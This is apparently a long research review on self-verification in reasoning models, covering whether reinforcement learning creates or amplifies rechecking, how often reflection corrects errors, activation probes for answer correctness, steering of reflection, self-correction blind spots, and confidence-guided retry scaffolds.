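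Tang and colleagues offer broader evidence on whether reinforcement learning adds abilities. During early training, they had the model try each problem 1,024 times and recorded the share of problems it solved at least once. This measure, called pass@1024, is meant to show which problems the model can solve at all, even if rarely. It rose at first and then levelled off, while the success rate of a single attempt kept climbing. They conclude that training begins with "discovery", when the model becomes able to find new solutions, and continues with "sharpening", when it learns to produce them consistently.

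Discovery in this sense can include solutions that the base model already produces, but very rarely. Suppose a base model solves some problem once in 100,000 attempts. It has about a 1% chance of solving it within 1,024 tries, so the problem looks out of reach. If training makes success a hundred times more likely on each attempt, that chance rises to about 64%, and the problem seems newly solvable. The measure can't distinguish this case from one in which the base model could never have found the solution.

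Much of the paper's reasoning suggests that reinforcement learning amplified reflection the base model already had. Its training method is designed to boost tokens that the base model considers unlikely, because those often begin a useful line of reasoning. Tang and colleagues traced the model's habit of writing "brain fart" and congratulating itself on "genius" ideas to internet forums in the pretraining data. They describe the early phase of training as unlocking dormant abilities and write that pretraining sets an upper bound on what reinforcement learning can achieve.

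### Created or amplified?

The evidence clearly favours the view that models inherit the word "wait" from their training data. Base models that lack the word usually don't acquire it during reinforcement learning, which can make it more frequent or eliminate it in models that already use it. Rechecking is harder to count, but inheritance also explains it better. Several base models, including the one behind R1-Zero, recheck their work before any reinforcement learning. Llama improved as much as Qwen only after it had seen examples of rechecking, which suggests that the reward alone was not enough to create the habit.

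Training also selects among habits, so amplification is an incomplete description. In Countdown, it kept checking and backtracking but dropped two other habits, and in OLMo-3 it made "wait" a better guide to errors. Learning when to check is a real gain, even if the model already knew how to do it. Kou and colleagues cite research by Venhoff and others that compared models before and after training and came to a similar view, that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use mechanisms its base already has.

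The answer could still be different for the largest models. DeepSeek found "wait" nearly absent early in R1-Zero's training, and Liu and colleagues found at least one striking example in its base model, but neither reports how often the base model wrote it. For Ring-Zero, there is not even one example from before reinforcement learning. Until someone publishes those rates, "emergent" self-verification at that scale could be a habit that the base models already had but rarely showed.

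## Does checking inside the chain of thought correct errors?

The injected-error test showed that a trained model writes "wait" more often after a mistake, but not whether it then fixes the mistake. To find out, researchers have compared the answers a model reaches at different points in its trace. Once a model has an answer, further reflection rarely changes it, although it corrects more wrong answers than one would expect from the headline figures. Researchers know much less about the checks a model makes before reaching that answer.

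### After the first answer

In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) collected 3,427 traces from each of eight reasoning models, with 7 to 685 billion parameters, on five sets of mathematics problems. A separate language model marked every line that gave a candidate answer, without judging whether the answer was right. People checked 426 of these markings and agreed with 94%. Kang and colleagues counted everything after the first candidate as reflection and divided it into stretches, each ending at the next candidate.

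In the invented trace about the cups, the first candidate answer is 6,000. The text from "Wait" to 145 is a corrective reflection, because it changes a wrong answer to a right one. The check that follows leaves the answer at 145, so it is confirmatory.

More than 90% of the reflections were confirmatory, meaning they kept a right answer or repeated the same wrong one. The share that corrected a wrong answer was mostly below 2%. Text after the first candidate answer made up 16.8% to 47.8% of a model's tokens and raised its average accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

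The 2% is a share of all reflections, though, and most of them follow a right answer, so they have nothing to correct. Repeated confirmations lower the figure further. Magistral-Small, a model from the French company Mistral, averaged 9.3 candidate answers per trace on MATH, so a trace that corrected its first answer at once would typically still add about seven confirmatory reflections to the count. The share of wrong first answers that end up right is more informative. The accuracy figures give a minimum for this share, because the net gain already subtracts any right answers that reflection turned wrong. The last two columns are calculated from the accuracy figures.

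| Benchmark | DeepSeek-R1-0528, first → final | Qwen3-8B, first → final | Wrong answers fixed, net (R1) | Wrong answers fixed, net (Qwen3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 89.6 → 90.0 | 81.7 → 82.1 | 4% | 2% |
| AIME 2025 | 85.8 → 86.2 | 67.9 → 70.8 | 3% | 9% |
| Olympiad Bench | 78.4 → 82.6 | 72.7 → 80.3 | 19% | 28% |
| MATH | 95.2 → 98.4 | 92.2 → 97.4 | 67% | 67% |

Reflection corrected two thirds of the wrong first answers on MATH, but very few on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). Across all eight models and five benchmarks, final answers were more accurate than first answers in 35 of the 40 model-benchmark pairs and less accurate in three.

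Some of the larger gains may come from the scoring. AIME answers are whole numbers, but answers in MATH and Olympiad Bench can be formulas or lists of solutions, so the scoring program may reject an early answer that is merely incomplete or oddly written. R1 got only about 24 first answers wrong on MATH, so a few such cases would change its percentage a lot.

Kang and colleagues also tested what happens without the later reflection. They trained a small model to detect candidate answers and used it to stop Qwen3-8B at the first one. This saved 29.9% of the tokens and lowered average accuracy from 84.7% to 80.9%. They describe this drop of 3.8 points as modest, but it means about a quarter more wrong answers. Using another small model to judge from the question whether to allow up to three candidates saved 24.5% of the tokens and lowered accuracy to 81.8%.

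### Checks before the first answer

The main objection to this method is that it misses every check made before the first candidate answer. R1 writes about 7,200 tokens on average before that point, and they can include several rounds of criticism and revision. If a trace miscounts the plates and corrects the count before it prices a cup, the method records a correct first answer and no reflection.

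In *Self-Verification Dilemma*, Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 label every step of the traces from four models, and it classed roughly a third of the steps as reflective. In Qwen3-8B's traces, between 40% and 58% of the reflective steps rechecked an existing result. Most of the others were "rethinks", in which the model changed its strategy. About 85% to 95% of the rechecks confirmed the earlier result.

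The remaining 5% to 15% of rechecks found an error. At 10%, a trace with 20 rechecks would include two corrections, and either could decide the final answer. The share is uncertain, however. When Long and colleagues collected 10,000 rechecks from a different set of problems, GPT-5 judged about 30% of them necessary, meaning that they had found an error or corrected a result. The researchers discarded unclear cases, which may explain part of the difference.

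They then interrupted rechecks as the model began them by inserting the sentence "This result does not require further checking, let me proceed to the next step." Interrupting every recheck they detected lowered three models' average accuracy by 1.4 to 2.5 points. When they interrupted only rechecks that resembled unhelpful ones in the collection, two models gained about half a point and one lost 0.9, and traces were about 8% to 9% shorter. Much of the checking was therefore unnecessary, but some of it helped. Stopping at the first answer may have lowered accuracy more because it also removes rethinks, which this method leaves in place.

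An experiment by Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *FoE*, suggests that a model is much better at correcting itself early in a trace. At various points, they inserted a prompt telling Qwen3-8B that it had made an error near the beginning. While the model was still working on its first solution, it properly corrected the error 67.1% of the time. Once it had moved on to alternative solutions, it did so less than 5% of the time, and usually either made superficial edits that kept the faulty logic or refused to change anything. Because the prompt told the model that it had made an error, the 67.1% doesn't measure how often the model finds errors on its own. The result still suggests that the method of Kang and colleagues leaves out the part of the trace where correction works best.

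Early errors also matter for a mathematical reason. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (Wolf, Wies and Shashua, 2026) treats a reasoning trace as a series of attempts in which the model can still see the earlier ones. Suppose a solution has 20 steps, and at each step the model is equally likely to choose a right or a wrong option. A single attempt then has about a one-in-a-million chance of success. If the model can identify the first wrong step after each failure and avoid repeating it, it will fail at most 20 times, because each failure lets it correct one step. If it can identify errors only in the second half of a solution, it may fail a thousand times and still have only an even chance of getting the first step right.

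Their theorem also covers less reliable reflection, provided the model has a reasonable chance of locating the earliest error after making that error several times. They also show that when a check marks a wrong step as correct and so makes the model more likely to repeat it, the chance of a right solution falls. This is a concern when most reflections are confirmatory.

Wolf and colleagues tested reasoning models on AIME 2025 by cutting traces at different points and measuring how often new continuations from each point succeeded. Passages of self-correction sometimes lowered the success rate and sometimes raised it a lot. *The Shape of Overthinking* (2026) reports that nearly all long traces backtrack, but on AIME 2024 correct traces typically first did so after about 2,000 words and incorrect ones after about 3,000. Incorrect traces were also more likely to be backtracking near the end.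 This fits the theory, although problems on which mistakes tend to come later would produce a similar pattern.

### Do changes of strategy help?

DeepSeek's "aha moment" was a change of approach, which is narrower than a recheck. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, tested whether such changes help. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-1.5B on mathematics, cryptic crosswords and Rush Hour, a sliding-block puzzle. They also trained two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on mathematics. Every 50 training steps, they sampled eight traces per problem at each of four temperatures, collecting more than a million in total. GPT-4o labelled a trace as containing a shift if it had both a cue such as "wait" and a change of strategy.

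They defined an "aha" event for a particular problem at a particular checkpoint. It has to meet three conditions:

- The model almost always failed on the problem at every earlier checkpoint.
- Its earlier traces on the problem rarely contained a shift.
- At this checkpoint, traces with a shift are right more often than traces overall.

Only 1.79% of samples met all three conditions. They are strict, and training provided few opportunities to meet them. The smallest model's accuracy in mathematics rose only from 31% to 35%, and it solved almost no Rush Hour puzzles before or after training.

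Strategy shifts of any kind appeared in 6.31% of traces. The smallest model was right in 2.57% of traces with a shift and 16.44% of those without one. This comparison is misleading because it pools three tasks, and about 83% of the shifts came from Rush Hour, where the model failed whether or not it changed strategy.

| Task | Traces with a shift | Right without a shift | Right with a shift |
|---|---|---|---|
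| Crosswords | 1.2% | 9.6% | 20.1% |
| Mathematics | 2.6% | 32.7% | 14.4% |
| Rush Hour | 14.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Traces with a shift were twice as accurate as those without one in crosswords but less than half as accurate in mathematics, though models probably shift more often on harder problems. When d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro compared traces on the same problem, the gap in mathematics shrank from 18 points to 8. The advantage in crosswords shrank to 3 points, which could be due to chance.

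Among traces on the same problem, those already going badly are more likely to contain a shift, so even the 8-point gap doesn't show that shifts do harm. Measuring the effect of a shift would require continuing the same partial trace with and without it. Shifts became no more helpful at later checkpoints, which is evidence against the idea that training made them useful.

These models are small, so the results for DeepSeek-R1 matter more than their place in the paper suggests, but they are inconsistent. R1's shift rate is 4.96% in one table but at most 0.25% in the test across temperatures. The same table implies that R1 solved only about half of the MATH problems, whereas Kang and colleagues measured 98.4% for a later version of R1. Perhaps the set-up cut off or misread many of R1's answers. Either way, these figures are poor evidence that the finding extends to strong models.

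### A prompted second pass

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro also queried the model again with a cue added: "Wait, we need to reconsider. Let's think this through step by step." Accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 MATH problems, rose by 8.41 points, from 32.2% to 40.6%. It rose by only 0.45 points in crosswords and 0.01 in Rush Hour. The gains were larger where the model had been most uncertain in its first pass, judging by how widely it spread its probabilities over possible next tokens.

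In mathematics, the second pass turned 50,574 wrong answers into right ones and 23,500 right answers into wrong ones. It fixed more answers than it spoiled because about twice as many were wrong to begin with. It fixed 23% of the wrong answers and spoiled 23% of the right ones. At those rates, a second pass helps a model that starts below about 50% accuracy and hurts one that starts above it. This may be part of why Huang and colleagues found that prompted review lowered GPT-4's score on grade-school problems, where it started at 95.5%.

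We can't infer much from the gain about checking inside a trace either, because a scaffold triggered the second pass. The cue also included an instruction to think step by step, which can improve answers even if the model doesn't reconsider its first one. A second pass with that instruction alone would have been a useful comparison.

### Reflections that spoil right answers

Qwen Pilot (2026), a team at the Chinese company Alibaba, used the term "oops moment" for the opposite of the aha moment. In an oops moment, the model reaches a right answer or a sound line of reasoning, then reflects unnecessarily and ends up wrong. The team noticed this while training Qwen2.5-32B by zero-RL with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. In one trace, the model had the right answer, wrote "Wait, let me double check", introduced a restriction about "non-isomorphic cycle graphs", and finished with the wrong answer, 15.

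*When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) examined 80 cases in which a 32-billion-parameter version of R1 answered an AIME problem correctly but got it wrong when given more tokens to think. In 54 of them, the model explicitly abandoned the right answer. In one case, it reached the right answer, 220, by a standard counting argument within 4,000 tokens. With 8,000, it changed the answer to 198 to correct for suspected double counting. Because the sample includes only lost answers, it can't show whether the model spoils more answers than it fixes when it thinks longer.

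Jiang and colleagues argue that later solutions spoil more right answers than they fix wrong ones. For Qwen3-8B on AIME 2025, they report that later solutions spoiled a right first solution in 15.5% of cases and fixed a wrong one in 5.4%. These percentages exclude cases where both solutions were right, so 15.5% is not the chance of losing a right answer, although the paper treats such figures that way. Kang and colleagues found that accuracy for the same model and benchmark rose from 67.9% to 70.8% after the first answer. The results may differ because a model can write a faulty alternative and still return to its original answer at the end. The two studies agree more closely on how rarely errors are corrected. In *FoE*, later solutions fixed about 6% of Qwen3-8B's wrong first solutions, close to the net 9% in the table above.

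### Checking that does not track difficulty

In two studies, models seemed to check their work more on easier problems, where errors are less likely. Long and colleagues found that all four of their models had the highest share of reflective steps on MATH, the easiest benchmark in a comparison that included AIME. Rechecks also made up a larger share of the reflective steps on easier problems. Kang and colleagues similarly found that Qwen3-8B gave 6.9 candidate answers per trace on MATH and 3.7 on AIME 2025.

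The pattern is less clear in absolute terms. After its first answer, Qwen3-8B wrote about another 2,300 tokens on MATH and 3,700 on the harder AIME 2025 problems. Relative to what it had written before that answer, though, the AIME figure is much smaller. The model also takes longer to reach a first answer on harder problems, and these figures leave out any checks it makes before that point.

Something other than difficulty may trigger reflection. In *The First Impression Problem*, Dang, Li and colleagues (2026) find that a model forms a rough guess as soon as it reads the question, and tends to reflect excessively when its later reasoning disagrees with that guess. The disagreement can be a sign of faulty reasoning, but the guess may be wrong instead. In traces from the small model Nemotron-4B, *Know When to Stop* finds more unproductive self-reflection when the answer is wrong than when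 it is right, even after controlling for length.

### Where checking works better

Some models do correct their own errors. In the multiplication experiment, the model trained by reinforcement learning kept retrying wrong answers on problems longer than any in its training, and later attempts often succeeded. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) studied a model that reasons in internal numerical states without writing the steps down. On multiple-choice questions, it settled on one answer and then switched to another 32% of the time, without any revision marker, and its accuracy was 34% higher in these cases than in the others. In 72% of the switches, the abandoned answer was the wrong option most similar in meaning to the question, so the model apparently rejected superficially attractive answers.

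A more direct attempt to improve self-checking came from DeepSeek. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a model to write mathematical proofs, for which no final answer can serve as a check. When they asked it to write a proof and assess it in one go, it tended to call the proof correct even when a separate verifier easily found flaws. They therefore added a reward for honest assessment. Leaving out a format condition, it was

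```
reward = 0.76 · proof score + 0.24 · assessment score
```

The verifier scores a proof as 1 if it is complete, 0.5 if it has minor errors and 0 if it is fundamentally flawed. The model's assessment of its own proof scores high when it predicts the verifier's score correctly and describes real problems. A model that writes a fundamentally flawed proof can earn 0.24 if it assesses the proof accurately, but earns nothing if it rates the proof as perfect. A complete proof with an accurate assessment earns 1.

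After this training, the model improved its proofs over up to seven rounds of revision, each guided by its own assessment. The proofs it rated highest were also better than its average proof, according to the verifier. With much more computation, including 64 assessments of each candidate proof, human experts gave it 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates. So a model can learn to judge its own work well enough to improve it, at least when the reward covers the judgement, which an outcome reward doesn't. A scaffold still ran the later rounds, because a single trace was often too short for the model to fix every problem it had found.

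Results for stronger models in 2026 are mixed. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) tested whether models could judge proofs written by language models. The last column counts a rejection only if the model also gave a sound reason and located the error.

| Model | Valid proofs accepted | Flawed proofs rejected | Flawed proofs rejected for a sound reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest effort | 78.9% | 73.3% | 55.1% |
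| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 49.0% | 39.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 35.0% |

Opus 4.8 was slightly better than DeepSeek-V4-Pro at writing undergraduate-level proofs but much worse at rejecting flawed ones. In the formula for retrying, the gain depends on how much more readily a model accepts a right attempt than a wrong one. If these models judged their own attempts at the same rates and could retry without limit, GPT-5.5 would multiply its odds of being right by about 3, and Opus 4.8 by about 1.6. These gains would be worthwhile, but a model may well be more lenient with an argument it has just written.

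In *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), the mathematician Shurui Liu writes that models believe their own proofs, much as human authors do, and that "self-checking suppresses errors only mildly". Rethlas, a scaffold, therefore gives each finished proof to a verifier that has not seen the reasoning behind it. On a question about algebraic groups, GPT-5.5 Pro alone produced a wrong proof, while Rethlas with GPT-5.5 produced a correct one in 44 minutes, apart from one faulty citation. A related checking system running on GPT-6 Astra found mistakes that OpenAI's internal model had overlooked in each of 11 OpenAI preprints. Liu worked on these systems and selected the cases, and Rethlas also searches the literature and makes repeated attempts, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the separate verifier. Still, it suggests that self-checking remained a weak point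 in research mathematics for some of the strongest models of 2026.

### What training improved

Training on reflective traces makes models more accurate, which is odd if reflection changes so few answers. Kang and colleagues investigated this by fine-tuning two small models on traces from DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-8B. They chose traces that gave the right answer more than six times and made six versions of each, cut off after the first through sixth candidate answers. Each training set had 28 million tokens, so those with more reflection covered fewer problems.

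Models trained on Qwen3-8B's traces scored 4.05 points higher on average when each trace contained six candidate answers instead of one. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of the gain and later reflection for 0.3. With R1's traces, the gain was 3.8 points, of which reflection contributed 1.15. Kang and colleagues suggest that training on reflective traces improves a model's first attempt at a new problem because each trace contains several ways to solve the same problem.

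A model can't learn much about correcting wrong answers from traces that mostly repeat a right one. But in the experiment that Zhao and colleagues cited, training on traces with corrections didn't improve this ability either, and varying the share of these traces changed accuracy by at most 1.7 points.

Kang and colleagues found a similar result when they compared two reasoning models before and after reinforcement learning. In the 7-billion-parameter model, first answers improved by 7.7 points, while the contribution of later reflection grew by only 0.1 points. In the 32-billion-parameter model, the gains were 4.6 and 0.3 points. Both models had already learned to write long reflective traces by imitation, so this comparison can't show how reinforcement learning would affect a base model.

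After their first answer, these models reread, recalculate and reconsider without a scaffold, but most of the accuracy they gained in training is already present in that answer. So the later checking shows that they have internalized the loop mainly in the sense that they carry out its steps. The accuracy gain better fits the other meaning of internalization, in which the first attempt already has the benefit of reflection.

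The fit is only partial, because Constitutional AI trained a model to answer immediately. The first answer in a long trace may come after thousands of tokens of work, including checks that caught real mistakes. A model that has become better at catching mistakes along the way still depends on running those checks, even though Kang and colleagues would count the improvement as a better first answer.

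## Does the model know when to check, and does it act on that knowledge?

Reasoning models recheck many answers that are already right and leave many wrong ones unchecked. Perhaps nothing inside the model distinguishes a sound answer from a doubtful one, or perhaps the information is there but the model doesn't use it to decide whether to stop or continue. Nelson and Narens would call the first a failure of monitoring and the second a failure of control. A better rule for when to stop could help with the second problem but not the first, because the model would lack the information the rule needs.

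### Reading correctness from activations

As a language model processes a token, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations or a hidden state. A probe is a small classifier that learns to predict some fact from these numbers. Researchers train the probe without changing the model.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, built probes for six reasoning models. They collected traces on mathematics and logic problems and cut them into pieces wherever a phrase such as "wait" or "alternatively" suggested a new line of reasoning. Another language model extracted the answer that each piece reached and compared it with the answer key. The probe then learned to predict that verdict from the last layer's hidden state at the end of the piece. In its simplest form, which was often good enough, it is

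```
p = σ(w · e + b)
```

Here e is the hidden state, w holds one learned weight for each number in e, b is a constant, and σ converts the result into a probability.

One of the models was an 8-billion-parameter Llama that DeepSeek had trained on R1's traces. Given a right and a wrong answer from the model's MATH traces, the probe gave the right one a higher probability 84% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The same model's probe for logic puzzles scored 67%, and most of the other probes scored above 70% on the kind of problem they were trained on. The probabilities were also fairly accurate, differing from the actual share of right answers by less than 0.1 on average on most problem sets. The gap reached 0.14 on AIME, where the test had only 30 problems.

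The probes transferred well only to similar problems, so they did not detect a single, general marker of truth. One trained on grade-school problems ranked MATH answers correctly 80% of the time, but ranked answers to logic puzzles correctly only 56% of the time, barely better than guessing.

Zhang and colleagues then used the probe to decide when the Llama model should stop. They cut each MATH trace at the first answer that the probe rated at least 85% likely to be right. This saved 24% of the tokens and lowered accuracy from 88.6% to 88.2%, or about two problems in 500. A 90% threshold saved 19% of the tokens with no change in accuracy. Stopping after a fixed number of answers gave about 82.5% accuracy at a length where the probe gave 87.4%. The model had therefore been continuing past answers that its own activations showed were probably right.

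### What the probe may be detecting

It is less clear that the activations contain a judgement of the answer itself. The test pooled answers from many problems, and easy problems have more right answers, so a probe that detected only difficulty would also score above chance. Such a probe could also save tokens by stopping early on easy problems. Prediction worked to some extent even near the start of a piece, long before the model had reached the answer. That early signal looks more like an estimate of the problem's difficulty, or of how well the work is going, than a judgement of a finished answer. Comparing right and wrong answers to the same problem would help separate these explanations.

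The probe worked much less well on an ordinary Llama of the same size that had not learned to write long traces. Zhang and colleagues suggest that training on such traces strengthens the signal. They may be right, but long traces also contain checks, and a hidden state that comes after three successful checks can reflect their results. The comparison is also weak evidence about reinforcement learning, because five of the six reasoning models had learned by imitating R1's traces. The sixth, QwQ-32B, had gone through reinforcement learning and gave similar results, but Zhang and colleagues did not probe the same model before that training.

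A researcher may be able to extract information from a model that the model itself cannot use. In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026), Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues tested whether models have access to some of their own internal states. They asked questions that included a misleading claim, such as that the capital of France is New York. To measure how strongly each candidate answer was represented in the hidden states, they inserted those states into a neutral prompt and recorded how often the resulting text named the candidate.

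The models then saw examples labelled with this measure and had to predict it for new cases. Their predictions were often much more accurate than chance, and they changed when the researchers artificially strengthened one candidate. This suggests that the models have some access to their internal states. But a strong belief can still be wrong, so the result isn't evidence that models can tell when they have made a mistake.

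### Turning reflection up and down

If a hidden state contains information about reflection, changing that state might change how much the model reflects. *From Emergence to Control* (Zhu, Jiang et al., 2025) tested this on models before and after they learned to write reasoning traces by imitating R1. The later models are often wrongly described as products of reinforcement learning.

The base model Qwen2.5-1.5B reflected on only 0.6% of MATH problems. When Zhu and colleagues gave it the trained model's working up to the point where that model had written "wait", it reflected 18.6% of the time, while the trained model nearly always did. Some of the base model's increase may come from imitating the style of the text it was given.

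To find a direction linked to reflection, they collected hidden states at tokens just before a "wait", often a full stop. They compared these with hidden states at the same tokens in places where no reflection followed within 100 tokens. Subtracting one average from the other gives a direction v, which they used to alter the hidden state h as the model wrote:

```
v  = mean(h before reflection) - mean(h without reflection)
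h' = h + α · (h · v) · v
```

The product h · v measures how far the state already points along v. A positive α strengthens that component, and a negative α weakens it. The table shows the results on MATH problems with a positive α.

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy with more reflection | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.5% | 36.9% | 1,515 → 1,836 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 44.8% | 56.8% | 1,294 → 2,671 |
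| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 44.0% | 57.7% | 1,613 → 2,887 |
| R1-trained Qwen 1.5B | 84.1% | 87.4% | 4,755 → 9,458 |
| R1-trained Qwen 7B | 92.7% | 93.5% | 3,585 → 8,959 |

The models not trained on R1's traces gained 9 to 14 points, while the two trained on them gained 3.3 and 0.8 points and wrote at least twice as much. Those two had less room to improve and already reflected a great deal. Weakening the direction in the larger R1-trained model cut its output by 32% and its accuracy by 1.5 points.

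Steering did more than make the model produce the word "wait". The steering direction differed from the model's internal representation of that word, and a direction taken from science questions worked about as well on mathematics. When the researchers instead added "wait" to the end of short answers, Qwen2.5 7B gained only 1.2 points and Llama lost 3.9, although both wrote much more than they did under steering.

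Still, steering applies the same α whether the last step was right or wrong, and the experiment did not measure whether the extra reflections came after errors. In the earlier injected-error test, sensitivity was separate from the overall tendency to write revision markers. Steering clearly changes that tendency, but its effect on sensitivity is unknown.

### The same error in two places

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested whether models overlook errors because they can't recognize them or because they don't start looking. He took a question with a wrong answer and presented it in two ways. In one version the error was part of the user's message, and in the other it was part of the model's own reply, which the model could then continue. The wording was the same. He defined the blind spot as

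```
blind spot = 1 - (accuracy with own error / accuracy with user's error)
```

A blind spot of 0 means the model recovers as often from an error in its own reply as from one supplied by the user, and 1 means it never recovers from an error in its own reply. On grade-school problems, a small Llama trained on R1's traces reached the right answer 69.2% of the time when the error came from the user and 59.9% when it was in the model's reply, so its blind spot was 1 − 0.599/0.692, or about 0.13.

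Fourteen open models without long reasoning often failed to correct errors in their own replies that they could correct in a user's message, with an average blind spot of 64.5%. The errors ranged from trivial slips to real mistakes in solutions that other models had written. In the simplest example, a model corrected a user who said 1 + 1 was 3, but ended its turn without comment when the same error was in its own reply.

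The two versions differ in where the error appears as well as in who made it. When the user supplies the error, the model starts a new reply and has to write something, whereas a reply containing its own error may already look complete, making it most natural to stop. Tsui acknowledges that his design can't separate the speaker's role from the position in the conversation, so some of the blind spot may be a habit of stopping after an answer.

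Adding "Wait" after the error prevents that, and it reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. The table shows how often models recovered from an error in their own reply, averaged over the three problem sets.

| Model without long reasoning | As it is | With "Wait" added | Reasoning counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 56.7% | 90.2% | 90.8% |
| phi-4 | 32.5% | 70.1% | 70.7% |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking off | 4.5% | 79.3% | 89.4% |
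| Qwen3-235B, thinking off | 32.8% | 85.6% | 87.6% |

Reasoning models had a small blind spot or even a negative one, meaning they corrected their own errors slightly more often than the user's. Several of them, including R1, were trained with reinforcement learning, but they were also fine-tuned on reasoning traces, and fine-tuning alone can remove much of the blind spot. Tsui trained a small Llama on 5,306 reasoning traces, nearly all about subjects other than mathematics, and its blind spot on his tests shrank by 76%. The median example in the fine-tuning data for ordinary assistants, by contrast, contained no words such as "wait" or "hold on".

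The Qwen3 rows compare the same weights with thinking on and off. The 32-billion-parameter model usually corrected itself with thinking on and almost never did with it off. The program or person calling the model chooses the mode, so whether a model corrects itself can depend on an outside setting, even when its weights contain the ability.

Tsui averaged the difference in activations between a user's error and the model's own, measured at the last token of the error, much as Zhu and colleagues had done for reflection. Shifting two small models' activations towards the state for a user's error made them correct more of their own errors. Adding "Wait" also helped but barely moved the activations along this direction, so there seem to be at least two ways to start a correction.

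All these results come from planted errors, which the models could usually recognize. When Tsui took errors that models had made themselves and left uncorrected, and presented them as the user's, the models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. This is a lower bound on how many they could have caught, since a model may know enough to fix an error and still fail to do so, whether the error is presented as its own or the user's. But the low rate suggests that starting a check is often not the main obstacle. It also explains why "Wait" worked so well after planted errors and did so little for the models' ordinary answers in the steering experiment. Since every test case contained an error, the benchmark can't show how many right answers would become wrong if "Wait" were added.

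### Confidence reports from nine models

A model can also state its confidence in words, which an outside program can read without access to activations. *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It* collected such reports from nine models on 100 questions in text, code and images. Before solving a question, each model rated from 0 to 1 how likely it felt it was to know the answer. It was not allowed to calculate anything before giving this rating. After answering, it rated how likely the answer was to be right. The two ratings are called "feeling of knowing" and "judgment of learning", terms from the research on human memory that Nelson and Narens drew on.

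The scores generally predicted success. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS, the score after answering was higher for a right answer than for a wrong one in 87% of random pairs. For Google's Gemma 4, the figure was 66%. The scores were much less reliable as estimates of accuracy. GPT-OSS's stated confidence differed from its actual accuracy by 0.41 on average, and Gemini 3 Flash's by 0.53. Only Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed every test of how well its scores ranked answers and how closely they matched its accuracy. Trinity, another model, got only four of the 100 questions right, so its apparently good ranking depends on how it scored those four answers.

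If the models used this information, we would expect them to reason longer when their confidence was low. The study sorted each model's questions into low, medium and high confidence and compared the lengths of the reasoning. No model consistently reasoned longer on its low-confidence questions. Anthropic's models often wrote less when their confidence was high, but several open-weight models wrote more.

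Response length is a crude measure of whether a model acts on its confidence. A hard question may need more working even if the model never checks its answer, and a model may reasonably stop early when it has little chance of succeeding. The result therefore shows that confidence and effort are poorly matched, but not that models ignore their confidence altogether. This fits the probe's finding that a model kept going after reaching answers that its internal state indicated were probably correct.

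### A controller outside the model

The study then built a scaffold, called a "metacognitive harness", to act on the reports. It used only Sonnet 4.6 and left the weights unchanged.

1. The scaffold asks for the first confidence score, before any solving.
2. It asks for a solution, a second confidence score and a short reason for that score.
3. A small classifier, fitted to the results on the 100 questions, combines the two scores and decides whether to accept the answer or try again.
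4. For a new attempt, the model sees its earlier answers, scores and reasons, with an instruction to try a different method. It does not see its earlier reasoning, which might lead it to repeat the same mistake.
5. If there are several attempts, a fresh call to the model compares their reasoning and selects one. This call doesn't see the confidence scores and may not write a new answer.

The monitoring thus comes from the model and the control from the scaffold. The test consisted of 1,859 expert-level science questions, programming problems and problems with images. Besides Self-Refine, the comparison included "budget forcing", which adds a word such as "Wait" when the model would otherwise stop too early. In the second-to-last column, a question counts as solved if any attempt was right, regardless of which answer the method chose.

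| Method | Accuracy | Average attempts | Any attempt right | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single pass | 48.3% | 1.0 | – | $0.29 |
| Self-Refine | 52.4% | 1.5 | 56.6% | $0.45 |
| Budget forcing | 51.5% | 1.0 | 51.5% | $0.67 |
| Four attempts, scored by a separate reward model | 49.8% | 4.0 | 60.5% | $1.32 |
| Four attempts, combined by a language model | 53.7% | 4.0 | 60.5% | $1.42 |
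| Metacognitive harness | 56.9% | 2.4 | 62.2% | $0.78 |

The harness raised accuracy by 12 points on the science questions, 10 on programming and 5 on images. It helped most when the model was unsure. Accuracy rose from 16% to 42% when confidence in the first answer was low, but fell from 67% to 64% when confidence was high. On the hardest programming problems, the gain was almost 20 points. A single pass already solved 95% of the easy ones, and the harness did slightly worse on those.

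### How much of the gain is extra computation?

Extra computation alone can't explain the harness's results. The harness cost 2.7 times as much as a single pass, so some improvement was likely, but both methods that always made four attempts cost more and gained less. Budget forcing, which makes the trace longer, was also poor value, because Self-Refine gained slightly more for less than half of the extra cost. Self-Refine, a loop from 2023 that had done almost nothing for arithmetic in earlier tests, was the cheapest way to improve on a single pass, at 16 cents for 4 points.

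It is harder to show that the confidence scores were responsible for the harness's advantage. The harness differs from the method that combined four attempts in several ways, including the feedback it passes to new attempts and the rule that the final call must choose an existing answer. A smaller experiment on 100 questions changed one part at a time:

| Version | Accuracy | Average attempts |
|---|---|---|
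| Single pass | 44.0% | 1.0 |
| Full harness | 47.0% | 2.58 |
| Retries at random | 45.7% | 2.58 |
| No score before solving | 45.0% | 2.83 |
| No score after answering | 42.0% | 3.06 |
| Earlier reasoning shown to new attempts | 40.0% | 3.09 |
| Always four attempts, last answer kept | 40.0% | 4.0 |
| Always four attempts, most confident answer kept | 44.0% | 4.0 |

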